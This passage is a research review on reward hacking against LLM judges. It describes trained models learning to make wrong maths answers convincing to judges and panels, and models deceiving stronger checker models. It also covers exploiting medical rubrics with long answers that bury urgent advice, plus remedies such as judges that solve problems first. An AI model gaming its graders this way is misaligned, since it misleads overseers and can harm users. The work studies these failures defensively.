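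Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found that when judges could see a reference answer, models exploited them only on hard problems. They also found that an audit before training could usually predict which weakness a model would exploit first.

### Rewarding correct answers instead

To check that the judge's reward caused the inflation, Zhou repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. Accuracy rose by about three points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than one point. In the same comparison, training with the judge as the reward raised acceptance by 14 points and left accuracy flat.

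Zhou is the only author of this preprint, and none of its models has more than 14 billion parameters. The main result also depends on an artificial ban on reasoning, without which Qwen3-4B can solve most of these problems. A second experiment that allows reasoning is therefore useful.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two even smaller models by reinforcement learning on GSM8K. They wrote out their solutions, and separate, frozen judges scored them without a reference answer. The table shows the results for the model with 0.5 billion parameters after 150 steps:

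| Judge | Answers accepted | Accuracy | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 91 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 66 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 25 points |

Larger judges from the same family were harder to fool, but all of them could be fooled. In one example, the 7B judge accepted a solution that was correct until its last line, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41. Across 12 combinations of model and judge, the average gain in accuracy never exceeded 4 points.

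In a control that used the answer key as the reward, the accuracy of Wang's 1.5-billion-parameter model rose by 5.4 points. The 0.5-billion-parameter model gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its failure to improve with the judges can't be attributed to them. But it ended at 32% accuracy with the answer key and fell to 9% with the judges, and that fall can be attributed to the judges.

That fall also shows that a limit calculated from starting accuracy can be too low. A starting accuracy of 33% gave a limit of 67 points, but the gap reached 91 because training made the model less accurate. The limit always holds for the current accuracy, but calculating it before training assumes that accuracy won't fall.

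### Why more judges don't solve the problem

A natural response is to add judges from other companies and reject any answer that one of them rejects. Zhou tested this on Qwen3-4B's answers from one run, without any further training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
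| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Although the model trained only on its own verdicts, its wrong answers became more convincing to every judge. In this run, the effect was much weaker on Llama than on the other judges. Over three runs, the panel's average after training was worse, at 65%.

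Suppose three judges share a weakness for plausible wrong answers. Each independently accepts 90% of these, but only 20% of clumsy wrong answers. All three accept a plausible one with probability $0.9^3$, or 73%, and a clumsy one with probability $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. If 30% of the wrong answers are plausible, all three judges accept 22% of the wrong answers. If training raises the plausible share to 90%, this rises to 66%, although the judges have not changed.

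Zhou proves more generally that if plausibility drives every judge's verdict, making wrong answers more plausible can't lower the panel's acceptance rate, whether the panel requires a majority or a unanimous vote. To close the gap, at least one judge must reject the plausible wrong answers for some other reason.

The numbers from Zhou's panel fit this explanation. The trained model gave about 1,053 wrong answers, and the panel accepted 581 of them. If the three judges had erred independently at the rates in the table, they would still have jointly accepted about 497. So most of the panel's failure came from each judge's high acceptance rate, and overlap between their errors added to it. Llama alone would have accepted about 598, so the other two judges caught only about 17 of the errors it missed.

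In a smaller test, training directly against the panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

Judges also share errors when nobody is training a model to fool them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\phi$ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

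$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}.$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Methods that weight the judges' votes closed at most 11% of this gap. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements, because a third of the test items were chosen from those on which people disagreed most.

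Choosing more accurate judges can increase the overlap in their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accurate models share more errors than weaker ones, and that models from the same developer share more errors than models from different developers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as between two Gemini models. Leading models and open models shared fewer errors with each other than with models in their own group, so a panel that mixes the two should make somewhat more independent errors.

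Disagreement among judges is also an unreliable sign of reward hacking. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that if every judge rewards the same irrelevant feature, the panel's average score rises without any disagreement.

### Judges that answer first

Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, and accept only if the two matched. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, even though it could see the model's answer throughout. Under an earlier prompt to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if unsure, it had accepted 71.9%.

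That comparison used only 128 questions, so the 1.2% is probably a single wrong answer. A stricter version on the full test set is better evidence. The judge first solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones, both before and after training.

A judge that solves each problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate on the problems the model got wrong. Zhou puts that error rate at 7%. With the earlier prompt, the judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, about ten times the limit, so it can't have been solving the problems independently. Zhou concludes that seeing the model's answer influenced the judge's own answer.

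Extra reasoning may account for some of the improvement. When the experiment was repeated with a Gemma model, the judge that solved the problems itself could use up to 2,048 tokens with reasoning switched on, while the ordinary judge had 256. An ordinary judge with the same allowance would be a fairer comparison.

That repeat also showed that training against an ordinary judge doesn't always lead to exploitation. Acceptance rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. When the independent judge provided the reward, acceptance stayed within one answer of true accuracy in all three runs that Zhou tried, but the model did not get better at mathematics.

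The remedy depends on a judge that can solve the task. Zhou tested this on programming problems by having the judge pick the best of 16 programs for each problem and then running hidden unit tests. When a judge with 1.7 billion parameters committed to its own solution first, the gap between its verdicts and the test results widened from 58.8 to 63.7 points, because its solutions were usually wrong. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, the gap shrank from 37.8 to 22.7 points. A 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one.

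Even a capable judge can fail if it makes the same mistakes as the model. Suppose the model gets 10% of problems wrong and the judge gets 7% wrong. If the judge makes all its errors on problems the model also got wrong, and gives the same wrong answers, it accepts 70% of the model's errors.

The method also needs a single answer to compare. Two good essays or two sound pieces of advice will differ, so a judge can't reject one merely because it would have written the other. Zhou suggests that judges could commit to a list of criteria instead, but leaves this to future work.

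### Audits of open-ended answers

Without an answer key, researchers often use a stronger model to check the judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026; a different group from SPIRAL's) did this for general instructions and creative writing in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small judges to copy a stronger judge's verdicts, then trained other models to satisfy the small judges.

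When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, the trained models' scores from the stronger judge eventually fell. When the small judges reasoned first, those scores rose, but the researchers read the answers and found that the models had learned to deceive the stronger judge as well. One 8-billion-parameter model also scored about 90% on a creative-writing benchmark that used yet another judge. A stronger model is therefore a much less reliable check than a real answer key.

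A judge that applies its criteria correctly can still reward worse answers if the criteria are incomplete. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated this problem from judging errors. They trained models on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric, and checked the results with three leading models from different companies.

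On medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one. But when the checkers compared whole answers, they favored the model trained with the stronger judge only if they used the rubric. They preferred it to the untrained model on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, so the model could gain by writing longer answers with more claims, some of them false. The checkers may share errors, although their verdicts on individual criteria agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

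Criteria written by people and kept out of training are closer to a hidden answer key. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model whose score on its medical rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while its score on physicians' hidden criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told that a baby had a fever, the model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both hidden criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

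The paper attributes the problem to adding up points. Suppose a rubric gives one point each for urging emergency care, advising rest, suggesting fluids and listing symptoms. An answer that omits only the emergency care still earns three-quarters of the points. The paper proposes grouping related criteria so that an answer earns credit only if it meets all of them, and adding conditions that cancel the credit, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the hidden criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The untrained model's cautious answers met fewer of the rubric's other requirements, so neither model was better on both measures.

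Other remedies change how training uses the rubric. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that total scores in chat, science and medicine could rise while some aspects of quality declined, and made answers compete on each aspect separately. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria during training to make it harder for a model to rely on any one. These methods can't supply a requirement that nobody thought to include, though Xia and colleagues also try to infer missing requirements from overall preferences. Debate can also reveal them if the opponent notices them.

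The harm seen in medicine did not appear everywhere. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric preferred the trained models in dialogue and writing, almost unanimously in writing. But those judges were also models, and their preferences may differ from people's. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), the best judge's scores correlated at only 0.34 and 0.35 with human ratings of a reply's intention and style, on 50 examples. Auditing safety judges is difficult for the same reason, because people would have to label the attacks and replies that training produced, and the classifier could not have access to those labels.
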